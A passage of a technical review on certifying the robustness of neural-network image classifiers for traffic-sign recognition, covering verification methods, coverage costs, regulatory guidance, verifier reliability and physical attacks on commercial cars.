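One remedy is to divide the range of angles into short intervals and calculate the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take in each interval. These bounds form a box with very uneven sides. In a 48 × 48 image, a turn of one degree moves a corner by about 0.6 pixels, so dividing the range from −10 to 10 degrees into about 240 intervals keeps every pixel's movement within an interval to at most a twentieth of a pixel. A pixel on a black-and-white edge can then vary by about 13 brightness levels, but one in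 a plain area doesn't vary at all. Running 240 proofs is practical for a single photograph.

Smoothing can also certify such movements, but only for a classifier that decides by vote. Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, first bound the error from interpolation and rounding, and the strongest of their three defences gives a guarantee for each image. *TSS* (2020) simplifies the problem for shifts by rounding them to whole pixels and filling the gap at the edge with a mirrored strip of the picture. Its theorem for shifts would not apply directly if the strip were black. When a real camera turns, new scenery comes into view, so neither strip quite matches the road. *GSmooth* (2022) also reports lower certified accuracy for pixelation and for all non-Gaussian blurs, including the motion blur of a moving car.

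### A sticker at any position

Engineers can cover every position of a sticker because the number of positions is finite. A sticker of 5 × 5 pixels fits into a 48 × 48 image in 44 × 44 = 1,936 positions. At each position, the sticker's 75 colour values can take any value and the rest of the image is fixed, so a verifier could treat each position as a separate region.

Another method counts votes. A classifier looks at the image many times, each time seeing only a small part of it, and the label with the most votes wins. Suppose each view shows a vertical strip b pixels wide, with one strip starting at every column and wrapping round at the edge. A sticker m pixels wide can touch at most

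$$\Delta = m + b - 1$$

of the strips. In the worst case, each of these changes its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. If the winner leads by more than 2Δ votes, no sticker of that size can change the result, wherever it is and whatever is printed on it. For a 48-pixel sign with b = 4 and m = 5, Δ is 8, so 33 correct votes out of 48 are always enough. The guarantee involves no random sampling.

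The views can also show square blocks, for which *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (2021) gives Δ = (m + b − 1)². A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 such blocks, so voting over all of them would be about ten thousand times slower than running the network once. The paper makes block views practical by using only some of the positions and by exploiting the way a transformer processes an image in patches.

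This region matches its physical cause better than most, since a sticker can show anything. But the classifier must recognise a sign from fragments. If the first digit of a speed limit is 16 pixels wide, at most 19 of the 48 strips show any part of it. The other 29 look the same on 30 and 80 signs, so it would be difficult to get 33 correct votes for both.

### Learned image generators

No short formula describes snow on a sign. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, therefore let a second network describe the change. They train a generator G on pairs of clean and altered images. It takes a clean image x and a short list of numbers z, and draws an altered version of x. The region around x is

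$$S(x)=\{\,G(x,\ \mu(x)+z\,\sigma(x))\;:\;\|z\|\le\delta\,\}$$

where μ and σ are also networks, which set the typical change for each image and how much it varies. Wu and colleagues then join the generator to the classifier and give the verifier one long network in which only z can vary.

The joined network is hard to verify because most image generators end in an S-shaped function such as the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Like the products in attention layers, the sigmoid stays curved after a split. Wu and colleagues start with loose straight-line bounds. When the verifier finds a counterexample, they check it on the real network. If it exists only because the bounds are loose, they tighten the bounds only around that point and try again, which keeps the number of cases small.

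They illustrate the idea with a snow-covered street sign but test it on handwritten digits and the small CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes such as fog, brightness, contrast and blur. The verification competition has since adopted similar problems. In one group that Ladner and colleagues describe, a generator slants handwritten digits. In another, a generator draws a taxiway, given an aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings.

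Those last two numbers have no units. A safety engineer can't tell what visibility in metres corresponds to 0.8, or whether the range includes a wet taxiway at dusk. The same δ also represents a different amount of change for each image and generator, because σ(x) scales it.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is limited by the quality of the generator. They argue that failed proofs are still useful, because an engineer can look at the counterexample to see which of the two networks is at fault. But a successful proof produces no image to inspect. If the generator never produces images of heavy snow, the property is easier to prove, and the result doesn't show that snow was left out.

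### Rendered scenes with a moving camera

A renderer computes an image from a three-dimensional model of a scene, so its inputs do have units. *Abstract Rendering* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on every image a camera could take from a continuous range of positions and directions. Its scenes are Gaussian splats, collections of soft coloured blobs that software fits to ordinary photographs. The largest test scene has about 878,000 blobs.

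An ordinary renderer projects each blob onto the image, calculates its opacity $a_i$ at a given pixel, and adds up the colours $c_i$, dimming each one by the blobs in front of it:

$$\text{colour}=\sum_i a_i\,c_i\prod_{j\ \text{in front of}\ i}(1-a_j)$$

Li and colleagues carry linear bounds through these steps, much as a verifier carries them through the layers of a network. Computing the opacity requires inverting a matrix, which can involve dividing by a number that may be close to zero, and this gives very loose bounds. They replace the inverse with a series of multiplications around a fixed reference matrix. In one example, this reduces the width of the bounds from 1.22 to 0.70, while random sampling suggests the true width is 0.66.

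The other difficult step is sorting the blobs by depth, because their order may be uncertain when the camera's position is. A simple method lets several blobs be in front at once and adds up their colours, so a pixel can come out white even though it isn't white in any view. Li and colleagues instead compare the blobs in pairs, so that each one contributes only once. In an example with three blobs, this lowers the upper bound for red from 0.653 to 0.575, close to the 0.574 found by sampling.

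The bounds are much looser for large scenes. The gap in the table is the average distance between a pixel's highest and lowest colour, and it can be at most 1.73.

| Scene | Camera range | Parts | Time | Gap, proved | Gap, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy bulldozer | ±0.3 radians (17°) about one axis | 60 | 138 min | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Airport | ±0.001 radians (0.06°) about one axis | 1 | 20 min | 0.40 | 0.02 |
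| Garden | ±0.05 units in one direction | 1 | 5 min | 1.10 | 0.08 |
| Tree stump | ±0.002 units in every direction | 1 | 10 min | 0.12 | 0.01 |

In the airport scene, the small turn changes a pixel by about 3 grey levels on average if the change is spread evenly over the three colours. The proved bounds allow a range of about 59, so a network would have to tolerate almost 30 levels either way to pass. Splitting the range of motion into more parts tightens the bounds but takes longer. For a pine-tree scene, going from 100 to 200 parts reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and raised the time from 48 to 82 minutes, while sampling gave a gap of 0.18.

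Li and colleagues compute bounds only for the images. In a second paper with the same main title, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) pass the bounded images to a verifier along with the network to be checked, which is a classifier, a version of YOLO or a network that estimates position. They also handle neural radiance fields, in which networks supply the colour and opacity of each point in space. They report an over-approximation error of up to 3 per cent against sampling, far less than in the airport scene. For a camera making a full circle around an aeroplane, their method finds the ranges of angles over which the classifier is provably correct. This is more useful than a single yes or no because an engineer can see which views still lack a proof.

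### Yang and Rinard's tiles

A renderer bounds the images for one range of camera positions. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) aimed to cover every position a network is meant to handle. Their method, Tiler, starts with the state space, the set of all states of the world that matter for the task. It also needs an observation process, a model of how a camera or other sensor turns each state into an input. Each state includes the quantity the network is supposed to estimate, so Tiler can check without labeled images that the network's answer is correct, rather than only that it stays the same.

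Tiler first divides the state space into small tiles and notes the range of correct answers for each one, from $l$ to $u$. It then calculates the lowest and highest value that each pixel can take for any state in the tile, which gives a box of images. A verifier bounds the network's output over this box, from $l'$ to $u'$. The error anywhere in the tile is then at most

$$e=\max(u'-l,\;u-l')$$

Suppose that in one tile the camera is between 10.0 and 10.1 units from the centre line, and the network's estimate stays between 9.6 and 10.9. The error is at most the larger of 10.9 − 10.0 and 10.1 − 9.6, which is 0.9. The largest such bound over all tiles holds for the whole state space. Even for a perfect network, the bound for a tile can't be smaller than the tile's width, so wide tiles limit how tight the guarantee can be.

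In the first case study, a camera views an idealised road with a centre line and two side lines. The road extends 50 units to each side of the centre line. The camera's sideways position varies from −40 to 40 units and its angle from −60 to 60 degrees. A small convolutional network estimates both from a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale image. Yang and Rinard divided these ranges into 800 × 1,200 = 960,000 tiles, each 0.1 units by 0.1 degrees. Each tile requires solving four optimisation problems to find the highest and lowest values of each estimate. The calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors, or a little over two processor-seconds per tile.

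| Quantity | Largest error, proved | Largest error found by sampling | Proved for 99% of the state space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways position | 12.66 units | 9.12 units | 2.65 units |
| Angle | 7.13° | 4.08° | 3.69° |

The proved maximum position error is 15.8 per cent of the measured range, which is too much for steering. The samples show that most of this error is real rather than a product of loose bounds, so better training would help more than a better verifier. The bounds also show where in the state space the errors are large, and an engineer could collect more training images there or exclude those positions.

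Smaller tiles create more problems to solve, but tiles wider than 0.2 also increase the total time because many more neurons become undecided. Yang and Rinard therefore also tried starting with tiles 0.2 wide and quartering only those that failed or took longer than five seconds, down to a width of 0.05. In about 9 hours, this proved that the errors stayed within the limits in the last column of the table for 99.7 per cent of the state space. Using the smallest tiles everywhere took 45.5 hours for the same share.

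Tiler keeps the boxes and uses them as a run-time monitor. If a new image lies in none of them, the proof doesn't apply and the monitor rejects it. Searching all the boxes took 1.04 seconds per image. Searching only the boxes for tiles near the network's estimate took 0.04 seconds, and this is enough because the estimate can't be further from the truth than the proved maximum error. Yang and Rinard tested 500 images from the modelled scene, 500 with random changes to each pixel, and 500 of a wider road with a double centre line. The monitor accepted all of the first group and rejected all the others.

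The second case study is closer to sign recognition. A laser scanner with 32 × 32 beams measures a flat sign from 30 to 60 units away and up to 45 degrees to either side, and a network decides whether the sign is a square, a triangle or a circle. The measurements contain random noise, so Yang and Rinard widen each beam's range by five standard deviations in both directions. For any state in a tile, the probability that all 1,024 measurements lie in the box is then above 99.9 per cent.

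They divided the distance into tiles that are narrow near the sign and wide far from it. A sign's apparent size is proportional to one over its distance, so they used equal steps in one over distance. With 60 steps, the nearest tile is 0.25 units deep and the farthest is nearly 1 unit deep. They tested an ordinary network and a binarised one.

| Network | Tiles per shape | Time | Share proved correct |
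|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5,400 | 17,124 s | 96.9% |
| Ordinary | 21,600 | 35,599 s | 98.6% |
| Ordinary | adaptive | 7,563 s | 98.6% |
| Binarised | 5,400 | 34.9 s | 96.3% |
| Binarised | 21,600 | 180.9 s | 98.3% |
| Binarised | adaptive | 34.8 s | 98.3% |

The ordinary network is provably correct for the triangle from every position. In some of the tiles without a proof, the counterexamples don't look like the sign, because a box also includes images that no position produces. In other tiles they do look like the sign, which suggests a real weakness in the network. Verifying the binarised network took less than a minute, but no tool has proved anything about the competition's binarised sign classifiers, which have 43 classes instead of three and much larger images.

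### How many regions a road requires

MetaRoom, a group of problems in the verification competition, shows how hard coverage becomes when each region is tiny. Its networks classify colour images of 32 × 56 pixels into 20 classes of indoor objects. According to Ladner and colleagues, the designers projected a very dense cloud of measured points into the camera from each pose in a small range, recorded the lowest and highest value of each pixel, and gave the verifier the box formed by these ranges. Each property varies only the camera's position along one axis or its rotation about another. Typical radii are 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees.

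A region that extends 0.00001 metres either way is 0.00002 metres wide, so covering one metre takes 50,000 of them. A rotation region is 0.0005 degrees wide, so covering 10 degrees takes 20,000. Engineers would need 50,000 × 20,000, or one billion, regions to cover every combination.

| Range to cover | Regions | Time at one second each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 50,000 | 14 hours |
| 10 degrees | 20,000 | 5.6 hours |
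| 1 metre and 10 degrees together | 1 billion | 32 years |

A thousand machines could finish the last row in under two weeks. But if the camera can also move sideways by a metre, in steps of the same size, the total time rises to about 1.6 million years, which no practical number of machines could offset. These estimates are also optimistic, because the benchmark's properties never vary two quantities together, and a joint region would be harder to prove.

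The benchmark's designers chose these radii, which aren't the limit of what a verifier can prove. A car's camera mount vibrates by more than a hundredth of a millimetre. If the images span 60 degrees, a turn of 0.00025 degrees moves the picture by about 1/4,300 of a pixel. Yang and Rinard's road tiles are 0.1 degrees wide, 200 times the width of a MetaRoom region. The tiles in the laser study are one degree wide, 2,000 times the width of a MetaRoom region, and the verifier still proved 96.9 per cent of them for the ordinary network. These scenes are much simpler than a furnished room, though, so the comparison shows only that far wider regions are sometimes provable.

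Ji and colleagues describe the first smoothing certificates for camera movement as limited to narrow ranges of camera pose and dependent on dense point clouds. A later version divides the range of poses into parts, but they judge that it still covers only modest movements.

Wider regions reduce the number needed along each axis, but the total is still the product of those numbers. If Yang and Rinard added one more quantity to the road scene, such as the height of the sun in 100 steps, their 15-hour calculation would take about two months on the same 40 processors. Two such additions would bring it to about 17 years, and three to about 1,700. The total therefore depends heavily on which quantities a verifier can leave free within a region. The two fog numbers affect the image linearly, so one region can cover a range of fog, whereas camera angles have to be divided into tiles.

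### Whether real images lie in the modelled set

All these guarantees assume that the real image is one of those the model can produce. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often this is true for road scenes. Li and colleagues took two of their scenes from real photographs. They converted two others from computer models and call the results visually indistinguishable from the originals, but visual similarity doesn't provide the limits on every pixel that a verifier needs.

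The argument that learned generators match reality is theoretical. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that if a generator is trained well enough, then for a real pair of a clean and an altered image, some setting of z will with high probability produce an image within a small distance β of the real altered one. But a real image that is close to the certified region can still be outside it, where the certificate doesn't apply, and a network can change its answer over a very small distance.

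Engineers could close this gap by adding a margin of β around each generated image and proving the property for the wider set. But the margin lets every pixel vary independently, so the verifier must again handle the thousands of varying inputs that the generator was supposed to avoid. The problem gets worse as the margin grows. Renderings of outdoor scenes often have a peak signal-to-noise ratio of around 27 decibels, which means a typical error of about 11 grey levels per value. The margin would have to cover the largest errors, which are bigger. Even the provable networks in the competition that were trained for a radius of 8 levels had a certified accuracy of only about 35 per cent.

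A statistical margin would be smaller. *QuantileGS* (2026) uses conformal inference to bound the colour errors in splat renderings from new viewpoints. These bounds hold for a stated share of cases, so a proof that relies on them gives a statistical certificate, even if the verifier is exact.

In principle, engineers could easily measure the gap by driving a car past a surveyed sign, recording the car's exact position for each image, and counting how often all the pixels lie within the limits for the matching tile. The requirement is strict because one value outside its limits is enough for an image to fail. If each value independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling outside, 36 per cent of images with 1,024 values pass, but only 0.1 per cent of 48 × 48 colour images, which have 6,912 values, do.

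With a monitor like Tiler's, a poor model mainly causes false alarms, because the monitor flags any image that fits no tile as having no guarantee. Yang and Rinard's monitor rejected every image with random pixel changes, which is correct for their noise-free camera model but would be useless with a real camera, whose images always contain some noise. They could widen the boxes, as they did for the laser scanner, but wider boxes also admit more images from outside the modelled scene. An image of an unfamiliar road that happens to fit a box would pass the monitor, but the error bound would not apply to it, because the correct answer for that road may lie outside the tile's range.

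### Where coverage is feasible

Coverage works best when two or three numbers determine the image and the geometry is known exactly. An aircraft on a marked taxiway and a locomotive on a mapped track both come close to this. Yang and Rinard expect their method to work for other problems with few state variables, even if the images are large.

Traffic signs meet some of these conditions, because they are flat and have standard shapes, colours and sizes. Suppose a camera sees a sign from up to 30 degrees to either side and up to 10 degrees above or below, and the sign leans by up to 5 degrees either way. One-degree tiles would then give 60 × 20 × 10 = 12,000 regions, or 516,000 for the 43 German sign classes. Verifying them all at one second each would take about six days. This estimate assumes that a verifier can handle one-degree tiles for camera images of signs, which nobody has shown.

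The six-day figure also assumes a perfect crop. If the detector's box can be off in horizontal position, vertical position and size, with ten steps for each, the six days become 16 years. A tight requirement on the detector's accuracy could shorten this time. The background and dirt present a different problem, since anything can appear behind a sign and dirt can vary too. Engineers could let the affected pixels take any value, as with a sticker, but the network would have to tolerate all of those values.

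A full street scene has far more variables. Each additional vehicle adds at least three, namely its position along the road, its position across it and its heading. Five vehicles therefore add at least 15 variables, and dividing the range of each into ten steps would give at least 10¹⁵ combinations, without counting the vehicles' shapes and colours, pedestrians or the weather. For state spaces of this kind, Yang and Rinard suggest verifying selected regions. An engineer could choose those where an error would be most dangerous, such as a pedestrian crossing in front of the car at a known junction.

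## What a certificate is worth as safety evidence

A safety assessor reads a written argument that breaks a broad claim, such as "this car reads speed limits reliably enough on German motorways", into narrower claims with evidence for each. A certificate can support only a claim that matches its specification. Other evidence has to show how that specification relates to real driving, and how much is needed depends on the kind of certificate.

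| Certificate | Claim it supports | What the assessor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Proof around test photographs | No pixel change within the radius alters the answer on these photographs | Reasons to think that the radius matches real camera changes and that other photographs behave similarly |
| Smoothing | The vote gives the same label throughout the radius | A car that runs the vote, and a safe response when it abstains |
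| Sampling or conformal bound | At most a stated share of random changes causes a failure | Evidence that changes on the road follow the same distribution |
| Proof over tiles of a modelled scene | The error stays below a limit in every modelled state | Evidence that real images lie within the model |
| Proof with a run-time monitor | The output is acceptable whenever the monitor accepts | Rates of false alarms and missed failures, and a safe fallback |

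### What regulators and standards ask for

Aviation has the most detailed public guidance on using formal methods as safety evidence. *IPC Project ForMuLA* (April 2023), the report of a joint project between the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Collins Aerospace, concludes that these methods can assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of EASA's certification objectives. The test case was a network that estimates the remaining life of aircraft bearings for maintenance on the ground, which is far easier to verify than a camera network. The report recommends no particular tool and says that scalability needs more work.

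Cofer (2023) says in slides about the project that it proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance". This means a method the agency expects to accept as one way of meeting an objective, so an applicant could use a proof but wouldn't have to.

EASA's *Concept Paper* (second issue, March 2024) is more specific. Under its objective LM-02, applicants must define measures of robustness and stability and set their own acceptable levels for them. For stability, the size of the perturbation should be representative of the operational design domain. An applicant would therefore have to justify a pixel radius of 10 based on real cameras and weather. The brightness and contrast regions that Elboher and colleagues used for the Airbus classifier would be easier to justify.

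The same guidance suggests checking whether a dataset is complete by dividing the input space into boxes along operating parameters, such as altitude or time of day, and counting the data points in each box. Yang and Rinard's tiles divide a scene similarly, so an applicant could report a proof for each box as well as a count. EASA also observes that nobody can codify every possible image background, and backgrounds are a problem for tiles too.

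None of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness, in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Unmanned Airspace, a trade news site, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. EASA (2026), a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, reports that a proposed third issue of the concept paper appeared in June. The conference paper lists robustness testing and performance monitoring among the evidence EASA expects, but doesn't mention formal proof.

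A separate research project covered data, generalisation and robustness, and EASA says the results will support its rulemaking and its work with the standards body EUROCAE. EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE have been preparing a standard, ED-324/ARP6983, on developing and approving aircraft systems that use machine learning. The standard mainly covers the development process, in which a proof would be one possible verification activity.

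An international standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023), is also devoted to such proofs and is organised around four properties. Stability corresponds to local robustness, sensitivity concerns how much the output varies, relevance concerns which inputs influence it, and reachability concerns which outputs or states the system can reach from a given starting set. The standard explains how to assess these properties formally but doesn't by itself require anyone to do so. According to an ISO/IEC catalogue summary, its intended users include engineers in autonomous driving, and formal methods may complement other evidence without being conclusive.

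The main road-vehicle documents are broader in scope. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation. A camera network that misreads a dirty sign is a typical case, and Yan and Yin also relate adversarial examples to this standard. ISO/PAS 8800, a more recent specification, adapts road-vehicle safety practice to AI components. Neither document appears to generally require formal proof, but both allow it as evidence.

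EU Regulation 2021/1958 covers intelligent speed assistance, which tells drivers the speed limit and warns them when they exceed it. Approval depends on how the finished system performs in tests, including drives on public roads. A manufacturer can combine a camera with a map and doesn't have to prove anything about the neural network inside it. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, combines track and road tests with an audit of the manufacturer's safety documents. More general UN work on automated driving also relies on a safety argument from the manufacturer. A certificate could be part of the manufacturer's safety documents, but it would not replace the driving tests.

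### From a failing share to failures per hour

Engineers usually express safety targets as failures per hour, whereas a sampling bound gives a share of a region. Ten thousand samples without a failure support a limit of 0.069 per cent, with 99.9 per cent confidence. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 108,000 frames an hour. If every frame were an independent draw from the certified region, the limit would allow

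$$108{,}000\times 0.00069\approx 75$$

wrong frames an hour. This is an upper limit, and the real number could be zero. But the certificate can't exclude 75, which sounds alarming for something with 99.9 per cent confidence.

However, frames on the road are not independent draws. The certified region surrounds one photograph, while a car passes hundreds of different signs in different light on a drive. Consecutive frames also show almost the same picture. If a reflection makes the network misread a sign in one frame, the network will probably misread the next ten as well, so failures come in clusters with long gaps between them.

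Clustering matters because the car combines several frames. Suppose it takes a majority vote over each group of five, which gives 21,600 decisions an hour. A wrong decision needs at least three wrong frames. If frames fail independently at the rate q = 0.00069, the chance of this is about 10q³, and the car makes one wrong decision in roughly 14,000 hours. If all five frames always fail together, voting doesn't help, and the car makes about 15 wrong decisions an hour. The sampling bound is the same in both cases, although the error rates differ by a factor of about 200,000. An assessor would need measurements from real video to know which case is closer to the truth.

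Stricter targets quickly require too many samples. The table keeps the assumption of independent frames and the confidence of 99.9 per cent.

| Wrong frames allowed | Failing share at most | Samples needed, all successful | Time at 1,000 images a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 an hour | 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 10 seconds |
| 1 an hour | 9.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 746,000 | 12 minutes |
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 9.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 746 million | 8.6 days |
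| 1 in 100 million hours | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 75 trillion | 2,400 years |

The target in the last row is of the same order of magnitude as the one car makers use for dangerous random hardware faults in their most critical functions. Reading signs would rarely need such a strict target, because the driver, a map or the planner can often correct a mistake. An exact proof gives a stronger guarantee than any row, because it shows that no input in the region fails, however many frames the car records there.

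For the road as a whole, it makes more sense to count signs than frames. Suppose a car passes 100 signs an hour and is allowed to misread at most one every 10,000 hours, or one sign in a million. Showing this with 99.9 per cent confidence takes about 6.9 million independent encounters without an error. That is about 69,000 hours of driving, or roughly 4 million kilometres at 60 km/h. A large test fleet could manage this once, but it would have to start again after every retraining. Neither a proof around a few thousand photographs nor ten thousand random changes to each of them can replace those encounters, because neither measures how often images on the road fall outside the certified regions.

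### Whether to believe the verdict

A proof's reliability also depends on the program that produced it. Ladner and colleagues count the results in the regular track of the 2026 competition that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The last column gives these as a share of each tool's verdicts.

| Tool | Problems settled | Wrong or unsupported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 | 0.03% |
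| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 | 3.4% |
| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 | 4.0% |
| Agate | 254 | 955 | 79% |

Agate's developer calls it an early implementation, and it scored no points. For the others, an assessor would want to know how many of these results were false proofs. A tool that reports a counterexample but can't produce a valid one has raised a false alarm, which wastes engineers' time but doesn't put an unsafe network on the road. The published totals don't separate false proofs from false alarms, so some of NeuralSAT's 94 may be false alarms. A clean record like Vibecheck's or PyRAT's isn't conclusive either, since a false proof can go unchallenged.

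Some disagreements between tools come from the tolerance allowed for rounding. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples slightly outside the region, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be right by the rules. This could happen, for instance, if a network is safe for every change up to 10 but fails at 10.00001. Ladner and colleagues now require the input to lie exactly in the region. If the output violates the condition only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample can't be used to refute another tool's proof.

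Computers round after every step, so the order of the steps affects the result. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics card and a chip in a car may add the same numbers in different orders, and the chip may also store the weights in only eight bits. A proof about the exact network applies to the car only if the correct class wins by a large enough margin. If rounding can shift each class score by at most δ anywhere in the region, the verifier has to prove a margin above 2δ, because the correct score may fall by δ while a rival's rises by δ. δ is small for ordinary networks, but somebody has to calculate it for the version the car runs.

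Programming errors can do far more damage. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) examined an existing certifier that compares each image's margin with the network's Lipschitz constant K. They trained an ordinary network on handwritten digits, then repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. These changes cancel out, so K should have stayed the same, but because of a bug the certifier calculated a much smaller value.

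It then reported that 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images were correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the images it had called robust. Anyone who publishes a network could use this trick to make the network look safe.

They found two more faults. The certifier accepted any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, although a tie is the least robust result possible. And when weights were tiny, rounding could reduce K to 0, which makes the certified radius unlimited. The design also had a weakness in how it estimated the most a layer can stretch its input. It applied the layer repeatedly to a trial vector, which can give a value below the true maximum and so a radius that is too large.

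Their own certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a mathematical specification. It uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers. It first calculates a limit $L_{i,j}$ for each pair of classes, and then certifies an output with top class j at radius e only if

$$N(v)_j-N(v)_i \;>\; e\,L_{i,j}\quad\text{for every other class } i$$

where N(v) is the list of scores for the image v. Dafny's proof covers the program code, so it rules out all three faults. It doesn't cover everything, though. The certifier handles only fully connected ReLU layers, and Tobler and colleagues say that some floating-point issues remain. The scores it receives, for example, normally come from a network that runs in rounded arithmetic. They also cite an estimate that verifying a program takes about ten times as much effort as writing it, which is affordable for a short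 certifier but hardly for α,β-CROWN.

For large verifiers, it is better to check each result than the whole program. The verifier writes down its cases and, for each one, the multipliers that combine the network's constraints into a positive lower bound. A small checker confirms that the cases cover the region and repeats the additions in exact fractions. For the first two-neuron example, such a proof would have three cases, each with a lower bound of 0.5. A bug in the verifier could then waste time, but it couldn't get a false proof past a correct checker. Similarly, EASA says that an AI-based tool in aviation may not need qualification, the formal approval for safety work, if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

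The drawback is size, because a proof with a million cases needs a million entries, and each entry is long if the network has millions of neurons. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on producing such proofs, published between 2022 and 2026, but the competition doesn't yet require them. Until it does, an assessor could ask for the same proof from two tools that share as little code as possible.

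### Attacks on commercial sign recognition

Even a correct proof about a classifier matters only if classifier errors affect what the car does. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025, tested four commercially available car models with attacks developed against academic sign-recognition networks, such as altered signs that a network fails to detect. The attacks worked in 2 of 30 combinations of attack and car function (6.67 per cent). Those that did work could be completely reliable against a particular function.

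Two successes in 30 are too few for a precise rate. If the combinations were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 to 22 per cent. The attacks were also designed without access to the networks in these cars, and someone who had extracted one might do better. The tests show that an attack's success on an academic classifier is a poor guide to what happens in a car, but not that commercial systems are robust.

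One likely reason is that three of the four cars keep a sign in memory until they have passed it, so getting one frame wrong is not the same as getting the sign wrong. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work in practically every frame from the moment the sign becomes readable. If the sign is readable for two seconds, or 60 frames, an attack that hides it in 95 per cent of frames would hide it in all of them only 4.6 per cent of the time, assuming frames are independent.

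However, memory makes false signs worse, because a car that mistakes a poster or a shadow for a speed limit in a single frame may keep that limit for some time. If each frame has a 0.07 per cent chance of a false reading, the chance of at least one in 60 independent frames is about 4 per cent. Cars can reduce this risk by waiting for several matching frames before they accept a sign, but that makes it easier for an attacker to hide a real one.

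This also changes what engineers should try to prove. Against hiding, it would be enough to prove that the system reads the sign correctly over one stretch of the approach, say from 30 to 20 metres away, provided the detector finds the sign there, because the system stores the result. This is much easier than proving every frame correct from 100 metres onwards, and the sign is large in the image by then. For false signs, one stretch isn't enough. The classifier would have to reject everything that the detector wrongly boxes on the entire journey, which is impossible for a classifier that must choose one of 43 signs.

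### Whether a local certificate should count

Supporters can argue that a local certificate provides evidence that road testing can't. A rare combination of pixel changes might not occur in millions of kilometres of driving, yet somebody could print it on a sticker. A proof shows that no combination within its radius changes the network's classification. Applicants can also report certified accuracy under an objective like LM-02, and its meaning doesn't depend on how hard the testers tried to break the network. Failed proofs are useful too, because counterexamples like those for the binarised sign networks give an assessor a good reason to send a network back.

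Critics mainly object that the regions are too small. The University of York warns in its guidance on assuring autonomous systems that verifiers such as Marabou give guarantees only for small regions around individual points. It suggests using DeepSafe, which groups similar data points with the same label and looks for proofs over the larger region around each group. This better matches how a network generalises, but distances between groups still depend on pixel values, which measure similarity between road images poorly. The university adds in its automotive guidance that traditional formal methods can't simply be transferred to learned systems, because the behaviour of learned systems isn't written in source code.

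A second objection is that other parts of the system cause many of the errors. In the 2010 system that Stallkamp and colleagues cite, even a perfect classifier would have left more than 5 per cent of signs undetected or misread. A local certificate removes a smaller share of the errors than a perfect classifier would, because it doesn't correct the mistakes a classifier makes on unaltered images.

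Making a network certifiable can also make the car less safe. Suppose an ordinary classifier misreads 1 per cent of normal signs and every sign that an attacker has altered, while a certified one misreads 5 per cent of normal signs and 20 per cent of altered ones. If p is the share of signs that somebody has altered, the certified classifier makes fewer mistakes only when

$$0.05\,(1-p)+0.2\,p \;<\; 0.01\,(1-p)+p$$

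which means that p must be above 4.8 per cent, or about one sign in 21. If attacks on the ordinary classifier often failed, as they did in the commercial cars, the share would have to be higher still. No road has that many altered signs. The comparison would change if attackers chose the signs where a mistake is most dangerous, or if certification cost only a few tenths of a percentage point in accuracy.

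A local certificate should count in the safety argument as evidence only that small pixel changes don't alter the network's answer on the photographs tested. The assessor should see it alongside the network's ordinary accuracy, with the region stated in physical terms where possible and the proof checked by a second program. It shouldn't be used to calculate failures per hour, because the photographs are not a random sample of what the car will encounter. If the certified network reads fewer ordinary signs correctly than the one it replaces, the manufacturer should have to explain why the certificate justifies the loss of accuracy.
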